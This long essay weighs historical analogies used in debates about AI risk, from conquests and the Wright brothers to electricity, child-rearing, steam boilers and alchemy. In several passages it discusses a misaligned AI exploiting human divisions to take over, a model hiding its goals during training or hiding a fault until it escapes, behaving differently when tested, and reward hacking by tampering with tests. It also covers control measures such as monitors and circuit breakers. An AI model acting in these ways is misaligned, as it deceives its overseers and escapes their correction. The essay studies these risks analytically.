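People who doubt that humans could stop an AI whose training gave it the wrong goals often cite conquests. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that pairs thirteen risks from superintelligence with historical harms, lists many. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with a small expedition. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with only a few hundred Spaniards and dismantled the command structure that held millions of people together. Portugal used slightly better ships and cannon to force trading terms on much larger states. The essay also includes invasive species, such as the rabbits that overran Australia.

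In each human case, the essay attributes the victory to better planning, coordination or technology, which a superintelligence would have to a far greater degree. But by the essay's own account, Cortés had allies among the peoples whom the Aztecs ruled, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population. Both men won partly by exploiting divisions on the other side. A misaligned AI could do the same, which suggests that the outcome would depend on how united people were as well as on how clever the AI was.

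The essay's introduction says that it collects cases in which a pattern like the one feared from AI "has already caused serious harm". Such a list can show that a small group is able to take over a large society, but not how often attempts succeed, because it leaves out the failures. For example, the essay cites the European conquest of Africa, but Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Many species that people introduce to new places die out without harming anything. The author mentions writing the essay with extensive help from AI, and a language model can produce historical examples for almost any thesis in minutes, so the length of the list adds little evidence.

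Some of the less dramatic cases are closer to how people use AI. The British East India Company began as a trading firm, then acquired an army, collected taxes and made laws long before Britain formally ruled India. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and he returned within five days. The board had the authority to remove him, but too many people depended on him for the decision to last. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* treats this as a small preview of a superintelligence that people cannot remove. The case better supports the more modest claim that people struggle to get rid of anything they have come to rely on, whether or not it is smarter than they are.

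The essay also uses history to argue that an AI would seek power whatever its goals were. The Jacobins in France, the Bolsheviks in Russia and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 wanted very different societies, but all of them tried to take control of the police, the courts and the press. This suggests that power helps with almost any large project. But revolutionaries who never pursued power are less likely to appear in history books. Those who pursued it were also human, and some probably enjoyed power for its own sake, which an AI need not do.

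Conquests are evidence about what might happen once a misaligned AI exists, but not much evidence about how likely developers are to build one. Developers choose how to train their models, whereas the Aztecs had no part in forming Cortés's goals. People may also have time to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that companies could protect their models from theft and use cheap AI systems to watch the more capable ones for signs of scheming. Billions of other capable AI systems could also exist by then and have reasons to oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those systems to cooperate with one another and exclude people, so this reply works only if developers have aligned at least some of them.

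### Whether these analogies are arguments

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks people should largely stop relying on such analogies. He collected ten examples from discussions of AI risk, including Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with nuclear war and Stuart Russell's with inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Barnett objects that these comparisons give people a detailed picture of AI that no credible model supports.

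One of Barnett's examples comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be cute when young and still tear off someone's face as an adult. He asks why Cotra did not choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised creature could be dangerous, but not that an AI is likely to be. He also objects to comparing AI to Google Maps, which makes AI seem safe, and points out that people worried about AI are quick to see the faults in that comparison.

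Barnett accepts analogies used to explain an idea, but he argues that anyone who uses them as evidence should search for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest the opposite, and work out a base rate. By this standard, the failure rate of cubesats is evidence about projects that get only one chance to succeed, while the loss of Mars Observer is mainly an illustration.

Pessimists, too, sometimes reject analogies that count against them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their book's online supplement that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, such as its ability to improve itself. Kraus calls this just another analogy, and notes that someone could easily counter it with another by saying that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas the precursors of superintelligence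 so far have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

One reader replied that Barnett had no tested model to offer in place of the analogies. Barnett expected companies to shape AI systems to fit into society and customers to choose the ones they trust, and he described this as a simple extension of existing trends. The reader pointed out that this expectation also depends on a judgment about which trends will continue, and that it made no concrete predictions. The criticism is reasonable, although Barnett had said he did not intend his description as an argument, but it does not make the chimpanzee analogy better evidence.

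Another reader defended the chimpanzee analogy as an answer to people who assume that a good upbringing will give an AI good values, and recommended pairing each analogy with a rival and explaining which is closer. This works quite well for Cotra's example. Golden retrievers are friendly largely because breeders chose friendly dogs over many generations, and nobody has done the same with chimpanzees. The retriever is closer in this respect, because developers do select AI models for good behaviour. But an AI model may be able to tell what its developers are looking for, which a dog cannot do. Researchers would learn more from testing whether current models behave differently when they detect an evaluation than from either analogy.

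## Precedents cited for optimism

Optimists cite dangerous technologies that engineers gradually made safe, inventions that took decades to spread, and predictions of disaster that did not come true. Some also compare AI developers to parents, who mostly raise decent people despite having far less control over a child's brain than developers have over an AI model.

### Control before power

Otto Lilienthal, a German gliding pioneer, made many successful flights before he lost control of his glider, fell and broke his neck. According to The Roots of Progress, news of his death prompted the Wright brothers to take up the challenge of flight, and they decided to solve control first. Over years of work with gliders, they learned to steer by twisting the wings, designed a tail that kept the machine stable and worked out how to avoid tail spins. Their rival Samuel Langley had a head start and more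 money. He put power first, hoping that a pilot could steer the machine once it was in the air, and his final experiment ended in the water.

An AI developer who copied the Wrights would learn to steer weak systems before building powerful ones. But the essay also stresses that the brothers had to learn from experience, because no theory was good enough to guide them and the published aerodynamic data were so unreliable that the brothers discarded them and took their own measurements. On this reading, nobody could have worked out how to control an aeroplane without building and flying one, and presumably nobody will solve alignment without building advanced AI.

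A commenter drew a different lesson from the same facts, and suggested looking for the AI equivalent of the Wright brothers' kites and wind tunnel. The brothers flew kites, studied birds, tested parts separately and built a wind tunnel to measure how air flows over wings. Flying a powered aeroplane before they could control it might have killed them, so they learned most of what they needed without flying one, even though they had no reliable theory.

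The second reading better explains why the Wright brothers survived, since Lilienthal also learned by trial and error but died in a glider crash. It also implies more demanding advice for AI developers, which is to put off dangerous experiments until they have learned nearly everything they need from safe ones. Some existing tests might serve the purpose of a wind tunnel, such as those Leike described, in which one model tries to lure another into misbehaving. But an AI model, unlike a wing, might behave differently when it is being tested.

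Another reader illustrated this objection by imagining that the Wrights had worried that aeroplanes would "decide" to fly safely until the invention of the jet engine and then all crash at once. Decades of safe flights would have done little to settle that worry. A third reader replied that pessimists had long expected AI systems to seek power in pursuit of almost any goal, and that this had not happened, which is some evidence that it won't. The inference is fair, but a system too weak to gain anything by seeking power would look harmless whether or not the pessimists were right, so good behaviour becomes better evidence as models become more capable of getting away with bad behaviour.

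The Wrights are also only two of the people who worked on dangerous technologies. The essay contrasts them with Louis Slotin, a Los Alamos physicist who died after a demonstration in which only a hand-held screwdriver kept a plutonium core from going critical, although the dangers of radiation were well known by then. If Lilienthal, Langley and Slotin belong in the same class as the Wrights, the class shows that care helps, but not that people are usually careful.

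### Jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is too early to work on making superhuman AI safe. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing such work to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. He expects people to make AI safe the way they did cars and aeroplanes, through "a process of iterative refinement". He agrees with many safety researchers that nobody can fully control today's language models, but he doesn't think these models are powerful enough to be a threat.

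The timing part of LeCun's comparison depends on how far away superhuman AI is. Engineers in 1920 had no jet engine to examine, and the first jet aircraft did not fly until 1939. If superhuman AI needs a design that nobody has invented, as LeCun believes, then there may not be much to work on yet. People who expect companies to reach it by improving existing models would say that researchers already have an early version to test.

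The claim about refinement has many precedents. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. Britain grounded the fleet, and investigators found the cause by putting a fuselage in a tank of water and raising and lowering the pressure until the metal cracked. Later airliners were safer. This worked because people saw the crashes, most of the industry survived them, and the remaining Comets stayed on the ground. Pessimists accept all this but deny that a misaligned superintelligence would let anyone ground it, and aviation history has no case that bears on that.

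### Electricity and the slow spread of inventions

Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course and its transformative effects to take decades.

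Narayanan and Kapoor link slow adoption to safety, though it doesn't improve a system's goals. They argue that AI does harm when people use it, so what matters is how it gets into important jobs. Organisations are cautious where mistakes are serious, and a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could run anything important.

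One of their own examples shows a weakness in this argument. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complicated models, but its faults came to light only when hospitals used it.

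Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence about institutions is stronger. Companies in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and early aviation all competed by cutting corners on safety, and regulation stopped them by making them pay for the harm. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and did best. Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample, because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and regulators have been slow to act. A misaligned AI that hid its intentions would be more like social media than cars in this respect, because nobody could trace the harm to its source until late.

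AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes the precedent. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research, improves itself rapidly and soon surpasses people at almost everything. The group agrees that factories may be slow to change, but the first organisations to adopt AI in its scenario are the AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades that self-driving cars have taken to the need for caution while the cars learned on real roads. AI Futures Project doubts that this reflects a fixed limit. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may be mostly due to the amount of data the software needed.

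The two groups also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that having access to a product is different from using it for serious work. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

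These figures are already old, and they get more attention than their relevance to alignment justifies. If AI companies can automate their own research, superintelligence could arrive while doctors are still using chatbots mainly for paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the software. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Electricity is therefore a poor precedent for the case that worries pessimists most, because dynamos could not design better dynamos.

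### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control whether or not researchers solve alignment, using methods such as monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each system access only to what it needs. In the guide, they write that this doesn't even seem particularly hard. They treat an AI that pretends to be aligned as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by inspecting the system's internals and using other AI to catch the deception.

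AI Futures Project answers with a different precedent, espionage. Good passwords and spam filters can protect an ordinary company against hackers. An intelligence agency faces far more skilled and patient opponents, so it also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. AI Futures Project thinks ordinary precautions will help while AI is near human level but will fail against a superintelligence, so it is essential that the superintelligence be loyal. If AI becomes that capable, espionage is a closer comparison than ordinary company security, but it isn't a very hopeful one, since even agencies that screen their staff carefully have employed double agents for years.

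How much control people need depends on how far AI can outdo them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit should be at the human level. People who seemed to have reached the peak of some skill have repeatedly lost their place to someone better or better equipped. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement there is in any particular skill.

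*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which members of both camps published in Asterisk in November 2025, makes their disagreement much clearer. Both camps agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They think things would no longer be normal if companies developed and deployed such a system within the next decade. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways tests don't detect, and that nobody should give today's systems autonomous control of anything critical. They still disagree about whether control would work on much stronger systems.

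Even the best-known advocates of the comparison with electricity use it to argue that a superintelligence won't arrive soon, because building one would require slow learning from the real world, and not that it would be safe. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still described the fundamental question as whether AI is normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from the same year, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some of the essay's readership, but it isn't evidence against its argument.

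In July 2026 AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries, so that the world has time to prepare. Factory owners took decades to adapt to electricity, though nobody planned the delay. AI Futures Project doesn't expect a similar delay to happen by itself with AI, so it wants governments and companies to create one.

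Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe because, they argue, it has no useful reference class. This is in tension with their reliance on electricity and the internet as precedents. They could reply that they use history to learn what slows the spread of inventions, not to derive a probability. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the precedent only as strong as the claim that the same causes will slow AI.

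### Disasters that didn't happen

Many people online argue that AI will turn out fine because earlier fears, such as those about coffee, overpopulation or global cooling, did not come true. But people have also worried too little about some dangers. Tobacco killed a great many people, and lead in petrol poisoned children for decades.

Coffee is a doubtful precedent for optimism. Kings and queens feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and meetings there did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

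People who worry about AI sometimes cite precedents too. Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good answer to anyone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible, but it is very weak evidence that superintelligence is likely, since experts have also correctly called perpetual motion machines impossible.

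Such examples prove little because of how people find them. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter about as much as tanks, each side is bound to lead in some of them. A person who set out to find a Russian advantage would have found one whichever side was stronger, so the example is almost worthless as evidence. If they had picked one of the hundred at random and Russia came out ahead, that would count slightly in Russia's favour. Likewise, history contains so many scares that people can find examples of both false and justified ones.

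A longer list of false alarms doesn't solve the problem if nobody lists the warnings that proved correct. The following invented numbers represent complete records for 1,000 new technologies.

| | Caused serious harm | Did not | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People raised an alarm | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Nobody raised an alarm | 30 | 870 | 3.3% |

Serious harm is six times as common among technologies that people warned about as among the others, even though four out of five alarms are false. Someone deciding whether to take a warning seriously needs to compare the rates of serious harm in the two groups. That requires knowing how many technologies in each group did and did not cause serious harm. A sceptic's list of the 80 false alarms supplies only one of these four counts.

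A fair count would also need a rule, set in advance, for what qualifies as an alarm. Researchers might take every warning about a new technology printed in certain newspapers between certain years, including forgotten ones. They should separate specialists' warnings from rumours, because their records may differ greatly. They would also have to decide how to classify warnings that people acted on. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase out the gases. It would be wrong to count this as a false alarm just because the worst never happened.

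Counting past outcomes cannot help estimate the risk of human extinction. Every prediction of extinction by a date now past was wrong, but anyone alive to check would find the same record whether the danger had been tiny or enormous. Failed doomsday prophecies are good evidence that prophets are often unreliable, but much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is.

AI Futures Project cites the early alarm about COVID-19, which proved correct. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate. The "growthers" saw how quickly cases were multiplying in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" reasoned that most of the world changes slowly most of the time, so they thought the worst scenarios unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. AI Futures Project admits that one could cite the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet in reply. It says people should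 only use their best judgment under uncertainty and not treat a lack of certainty as a sign of safety.

That is sensible advice, but in both cases the reasons behind the alarm were a better guide than the record of earlier alarms. In 2020 people could measure how fast the virus was spreading and knew how viruses travel. In 1910 people feared poisonous gas in the comet's tail, but astronomers knew the tail was far too thin to hurt anyone.

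### Children

Pope, who rejects the comparison between AI training and human evolution, prefers to compare AI with children. In their essay "AI is easy to control", he and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes their argument at length. They argue that parents cannot see or adjust what happens inside a child's brain, so they rely on good examples, rewards and punishments. These tools are crude, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want, yet most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well and treat others reasonably decently.

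AI developers have much better tools than parents do. They can read and adjust every number inside a model, control everything it sees during training, test it in many simulated situations, and reset its memory between tests. Pope and Belrose argue that if parents usually succeed without any of these tools, developers should find the job easier.

Byrnes replies that parents may not deserve the credit. He thinks children turn out well mostly because people are born with drives to fit in, imitate others and care about them. He finds it almost as absurd to say that parents shape children into kind adults as to say that they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, child-rearing is a precedent for training a learner that already has the right drives, and an AI has none of them unless its developers put them there.

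Pope and Belrose point out that innate drives must be fairly simple compared with a large AI model. Byrnes agrees, and guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, but says a simple solution is no help if nobody knows what it is. He also doesn't think developers copy these drives when they train models on people's ratings, because the ratings capture what adults prefer rather than the drives themselves. An adult's sense of humour, for instance, has little in common with the brain mechanism that makes babies laugh.

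Byrnes doesn't claim that this makes AI dangerous. He says that if training captures adult preferences well, optimists should argue for that directly instead of citing children. This seems fair. Upbringing might matter more than he allows, but a precedent that depends on the old dispute about nature and nurture can't settle the debate about AI.

He also doubts that the better tools would work on every kind of AI. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question, so researchers can repeat a test on an identical model. An AI that kept learning as it thought, as people do, would change with every test. It could also arrive at new ideas about physics, for example, without any new input, so researchers couldn't control its thoughts just by controlling what it sees. And people can keep a secret wish for years without their brains erasing it, whereas Pope and Belrose expect training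 to break up any hidden plan that doesn't improve performance.

Belrose answered that the argument holds even if advanced AI doesn't resemble a language model, as long as developers align a system by adjusting its internals directly and don't rely only on external rewards and punishments. Another participant asked for a reason, beyond a feeling that iterative design should work, to expect that developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next. That request is close to the pessimists' main objection to the Wright brothers comparison. The child-rearing comparison doesn't answer it, because parents don't raise a series of ever more capable children.

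Pope and Belrose concede that many people are selfish when they can get away with it. Most people's selfishness does limited damage because others can stop them. A superintelligence might be able to get away with a lot, so the closest human cases could be the few people who have held nearly unchecked power. Those people have behaved much worse than ordinary adults.

In a later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes much of human morality to one part of the brain's reward system, which he calls Approval Reward. He thinks optimists expect powerful AI to have something like it, as people and today's language models do, while pessimists expect it to simply pursue its goals. If he is right, researchers could make progress by finding out what gives current models this trait and whether further training preserves it.

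### Trained animals

People have also trained and bred animals for thousands of years without understanding their brains. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* responds to the idea that such methods are enough with the example of someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce, sees them doing it well and wonders whether they would invent birth control if they could. The squirrels' good behaviour is no evidence either way, because squirrels can't invent birth control. Humans went through similar selection and did invent it.

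The same reply applies to dogs, probably the best case of successful breeding and training. A guide dog will ignore food on the pavement and stop at a kerb, and its trainers never needed to read its mind. This is evidence that people can produce reliable behaviour with crude tools. But a guide dog works for its whole career with roughly the abilities it had when it passed its tests, and on much the same streets, whereas each new AI model can do things the last one couldn't. Developers test the new models too, but the example of dogs doesn't show whether they can keep finding the right tests as models come to understand more than the people testing them.

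## Past research projects as measures of how hard alignment is

Some people estimate how much work alignment will take by comparing it with past research projects whose difficulty is known. People who cite trained dogs or the Wright brothers are instead asking how alignment might go.

The best-known comparison of this kind is a chart by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks. It has five levels of difficulty: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. The height of a curve over each level shows how likely a person thinks it is that alignment is that hard.

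Engineers made steam engines safe over about two centuries, largely by tinkering. Apollo, an enormous government programme, put people on the Moon in 1969. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Computer scientists have worked on it since 1971, and its level stands for problems that need a new idea more than money.

The chart lets people spread their belief over several precedents instead of defending one. But a forecast also needs a chance of success at each level. Suppose someone puts 30% on the steam engine level, 50% on Apollo and 20% on anything harder, and thinks developers would succeed at these levels 95%, 50% and 5% of the time. The overall chance of success is

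0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.545,

or about 55%. Someone else could draw exactly the same curve, expect developers to succeed only 60% of the time at the steam engine level, and arrive at 44%.

### What would make alignment as hard as Apollo

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic used the chart in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* to explain why the good behaviour of current models had not reassured him much. If alignment only requires training away faults developers can easily detect, he thinks it is at the steam engine level of difficulty or below. One such fault is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how developers grade its work, for instance by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. Hubinger expects developers to cope with faults like this and thinks it would be embarrassing if they didn't.

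He thinks alignment could still turn out to be as hard as the Apollo program, partly because developers can no longer tell a good fix from a bad one once nobody can follow what a system does.

Hubinger's other main reason is training over long horizons. Companies would pay a lot for an AI that could run a business for years, and training on such tasks rewards a model for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation. With enough of this training, he argues, a model would consistently plan towards goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training, so that developers would not change those goals. Because it would already be scoring well, training based only on results would not change them either.

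In early 2024 Hubinger gave this problem a 20–25% chance of becoming catastrophic. He put 10–15% on training accidentally bringing out a misaligned character the model had learned from its text, and 5–10% on misalignment arising just from learning to predict text. By November 2025 he had cut the last figure to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text still behaved like predictors as they grew larger. He had no comparable results for training on long-horizon tasks, because companies had done little of it. But they already had tests such as Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, and he expected them to start training models on similar tasks.

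This argument is mostly about causes, and the comparison with Apollo adds only a rough sense of scale. The argument explains why two people can look at the same well-behaved models and disagree about how hard alignment is. Models that people can still oversee and that have had little long-horizon training would probably behave well whether the rest of the problem was as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as Apollo. Hubinger doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close.

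### Effort and the number of tries

A January 2026 essay, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, disputes Hubinger's confidence about the easier level. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly drove into a wall. The essay describes a hypothetical inventor attempting the same vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake would kill them.

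AI developers could be in that position when they move from a model they have aligned to a more capable one. Their methods might fail on the new model in ways that a little tinkering would fix, but the model could hide the failure until it had escaped. The author also describes a company that knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work to beat a competitor.

Several commenters thought this misread the chart. One took its levels to measure total effort, in something like person-hours, regardless of how people spend it or how many tries they get. Another thought the steam engine level covers only worlds where today's training and testing methods keep working all the way to superintelligence. On that reading, if a small hidden fault in a new model would kill everyone, alignment is by definition harder than the steam engine.

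The commenters are probably right about the chart, but the author has noticed that it leaves out whether mistakes can be corrected. Defusing a simple bomb may take ten minutes, and a mistake is fatal, whereas a long novel takes years to write and the novelist can revise any page. The amount of work a problem needs doesn't show whether it has to be solved on the first critical try, which greatly affects the chance of success.

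The essay's claim that people would "likely" die at the steam engine level needs more support. As one commenter observed, a new kind of fault could appear at any step in development, but that doesn't make one likely at every step, particularly if the last few went well. The author's off-the-cuff estimate is a 10% chance of extinction if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. The author doubts they will, because people cannot predict how something cleverer than themselves will think. Cugnot's missing brakes illustrate that worry but don't show how often it comes true.

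### Counting the work

If the chart does measure effort, someone could try to quantify that effort. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) does this in person-years, using rough estimates from language models.

| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | About 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | From the first rocket equation to the last Moon landing | About 3.5 million |
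| P versus NP | Since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in all |
| AI safety and alignment | Since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 so far |

By these figures, P versus NP needs about as much work as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo, although it comes after both on the chart. The author concludes that beyond Apollo the levels measure how much a problem depends on a new idea, which governments can't simply buy. So the chart orders problems by at least two things, the amount of work and the need for a new idea, and alignment could be hard in one way but not the other.

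The estimates are unreliable. For AI safety, one ChatGPT answer gave 12,000–26,000 person-years and one Claude answer gave 5,300–8,700, and the author found no clear reason for the gap. A commenter added that a person-year today achieves more than one in the 1800s, because researchers have better tools and share results faster.

To place alignment on the scale, the author also has to judge how much of the work is finished:

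total work = work so far ÷ share finished.

The author takes about 10,000 person-years as a middle estimate of the work so far and guesses that researchers are 10–20% done, which implies a total of 50,000–100,000. The full range of estimates for work so far gives a total between 18,000 and 270,000. The author concludes that alignment is harder than steam engine safety and probably easier than Apollo. But if researchers were only 1% done, the middle estimate would imply a total of a million person-years, which is close to Apollo. The conclusion therefore depends on the share of work already done, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

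People have misjudged how much of a research project was finished before. Robin Hanson once asked several experienced AI researchers how far their field had come in twenty years, and they said about 5–10% of the way to human-level ability. Hanson inferred that at least a century of work remained. *IABIED* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that he was right about the kind of research those people did. But neural network researchers, who mostly met at a different conference, were already progressing much faster with another approach. Estimating how much of the work is finished requires knowing which approach will succeed, and nobody can be sure of that yet in alignment.

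### What steam boilers show

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long treated the history of steam boilers as a precedent for software. She drew the comparison in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994) and summarised what went wrong with boilers in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In the first half of the nineteenth century, high-pressure engines transformed industry and transport, but their boilers often exploded. Engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in the cylinder, but they understood little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety devices, but these didn't solve the problem because the engineers didn't know what they were guarding against. Accident rates fell rapidly only well after 1850, once engineers understood how boilers generate steam.

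Pessimists could conclude from this that even a problem at the steam engine level needs a scientific theory before safety measures work. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, give a more favourable account of trial and error. They compared steamboat explosions on the western rivers of the United States with the distance passengers and crew travelled. The last two columns below show their rates multiplied by that distance.

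| Year | Person-miles travelled (millions) | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 8.0 | 4 | 30 |
| 1840 | 768 | 0.9 | 7 | 45 |
| 1850 | 1,624 | 1.0 | 16 | 256 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.2 | 6 | 111 |

Steamboat travel was already much safer per mile by 1840, before most boatmen had any correct theory of why boilers burst. Langlois and colleagues credit much of the gain to craftsmen who made many small improvements. Yet traffic grew so fast that there were more explosions in 1850 than in 1825, and many more deaths. Both accounts can therefore be largely true, since tinkering made each journey safer while the public saw more disasters.

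Scientists contributed before 1850, but their results spread slowly. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people, and the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and boatmen remained confused about the causes. In 1849 the government's patent commissioner printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

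Regulation also helped once it was strict enough. An 1838 law required inspections but set no standards for them, and Langlois and colleagues found that it had no effect on explosions. An 1852 law required inspectors to test every passenger boat's boilers each year with water at one and a half times their working pressure. The explosion rate in 1853 was less than a quarter of the rate expected from the earlier trend, though other changes around that time, such as pumps that kept feeding the boiler while a boat was docked, may have contributed. In Britain, boiler explosions on land also killed many people, but *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* records that they did not lead to regular state inspection.

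Alignment research has a fairly close counterpart to the quarry experiments. Researchers deliberately train small misaligned models and test which remedies work on them. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study. Hubinger wants to use them to study the long-horizon problem before it appears in ordinary products. A boiler bursts for the same reasons in a quarry as on a river, but a model that researchers made misaligned on purpose may differ from one that became misaligned without anyone noticing.

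Boiler makers had decades to learn, and when explosions killed passengers, other engineers were still alive to examine the wreckage. Leveson thinks learning from accidents is no longer enough even for ordinary modern technology, because a single accident can now do so much damage. She wants engineers to put more effort into preventing the first one. If alignment takes about as much work as the steam engine did but people can survive fewer failures, her advice is more relevant than the falling accident rate.

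### Alchemy, chemistry and fusion

Other comparisons use the history of a whole field. Yudkowsky and Soares call a chapter of *IABIED* "An Alchemy, Not a Science". The chapter discusses how AI companies approach the alignment of superintelligence, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*. In the book's summary, the comparison is with alchemists who fail because nobody has invented nuclear physics. Alchemists didn't know that atoms had nuclei, and turning lead into gold means changing those nuclei, which mixing and heating materials cannot do.

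Alexey Guzey uses alchemy as a reason for hope. In *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, he observes that anyone who looked at alchemy in 1700 would have seen centuries of failure, just as it was starting to become a science. He thought alignment had reached a similar point when Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to learn something about what a language model "believes" without people labelling any answers as true or false. Guzey thinks the main problem in alignment is evaluating systems whose work people don't understand, and he saw their method as the first practical progress on it. He admits he doesn't know whether the change has begun.

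Yudkowsky and Soares judge alchemy by its original goal, whereas Guzey judges it by what it became. Guzey acknowledges that chemists never made gold, though they learned an enormous amount about materials. Physicists eventually did make gold, but in quantities far too small to sell. Guzey's version is less comforting than it sounds for people who may have only a few years, because alignment research with the same outcome would produce a great deal of useful knowledge about AI and still leave developers unable to align a superintelligence.

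Guzey's other examples are flight and neural networks, which both failed for a long time and then suddenly worked. He calls such transitions the norm, but he chose three fields where they happened. People also spent centuries on astrology and perpetual motion, and neither became a science. Guzey himself quotes the writer Gwern's warning that success stories overshadow the many unlucky predecessors who tried the same thing.

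*Alignment's phlogiston* asks what turned alchemy into chemistry. Early chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. The theory was wrong but testable. Metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if something is escaping from them, and careful weighing helped lead chemists to oxygen. A commenter credits the change to discoveries about air, oxidation and the conservation of mass. Alignment researchers who wanted to follow this example would look for theories that a measurement could contradict.

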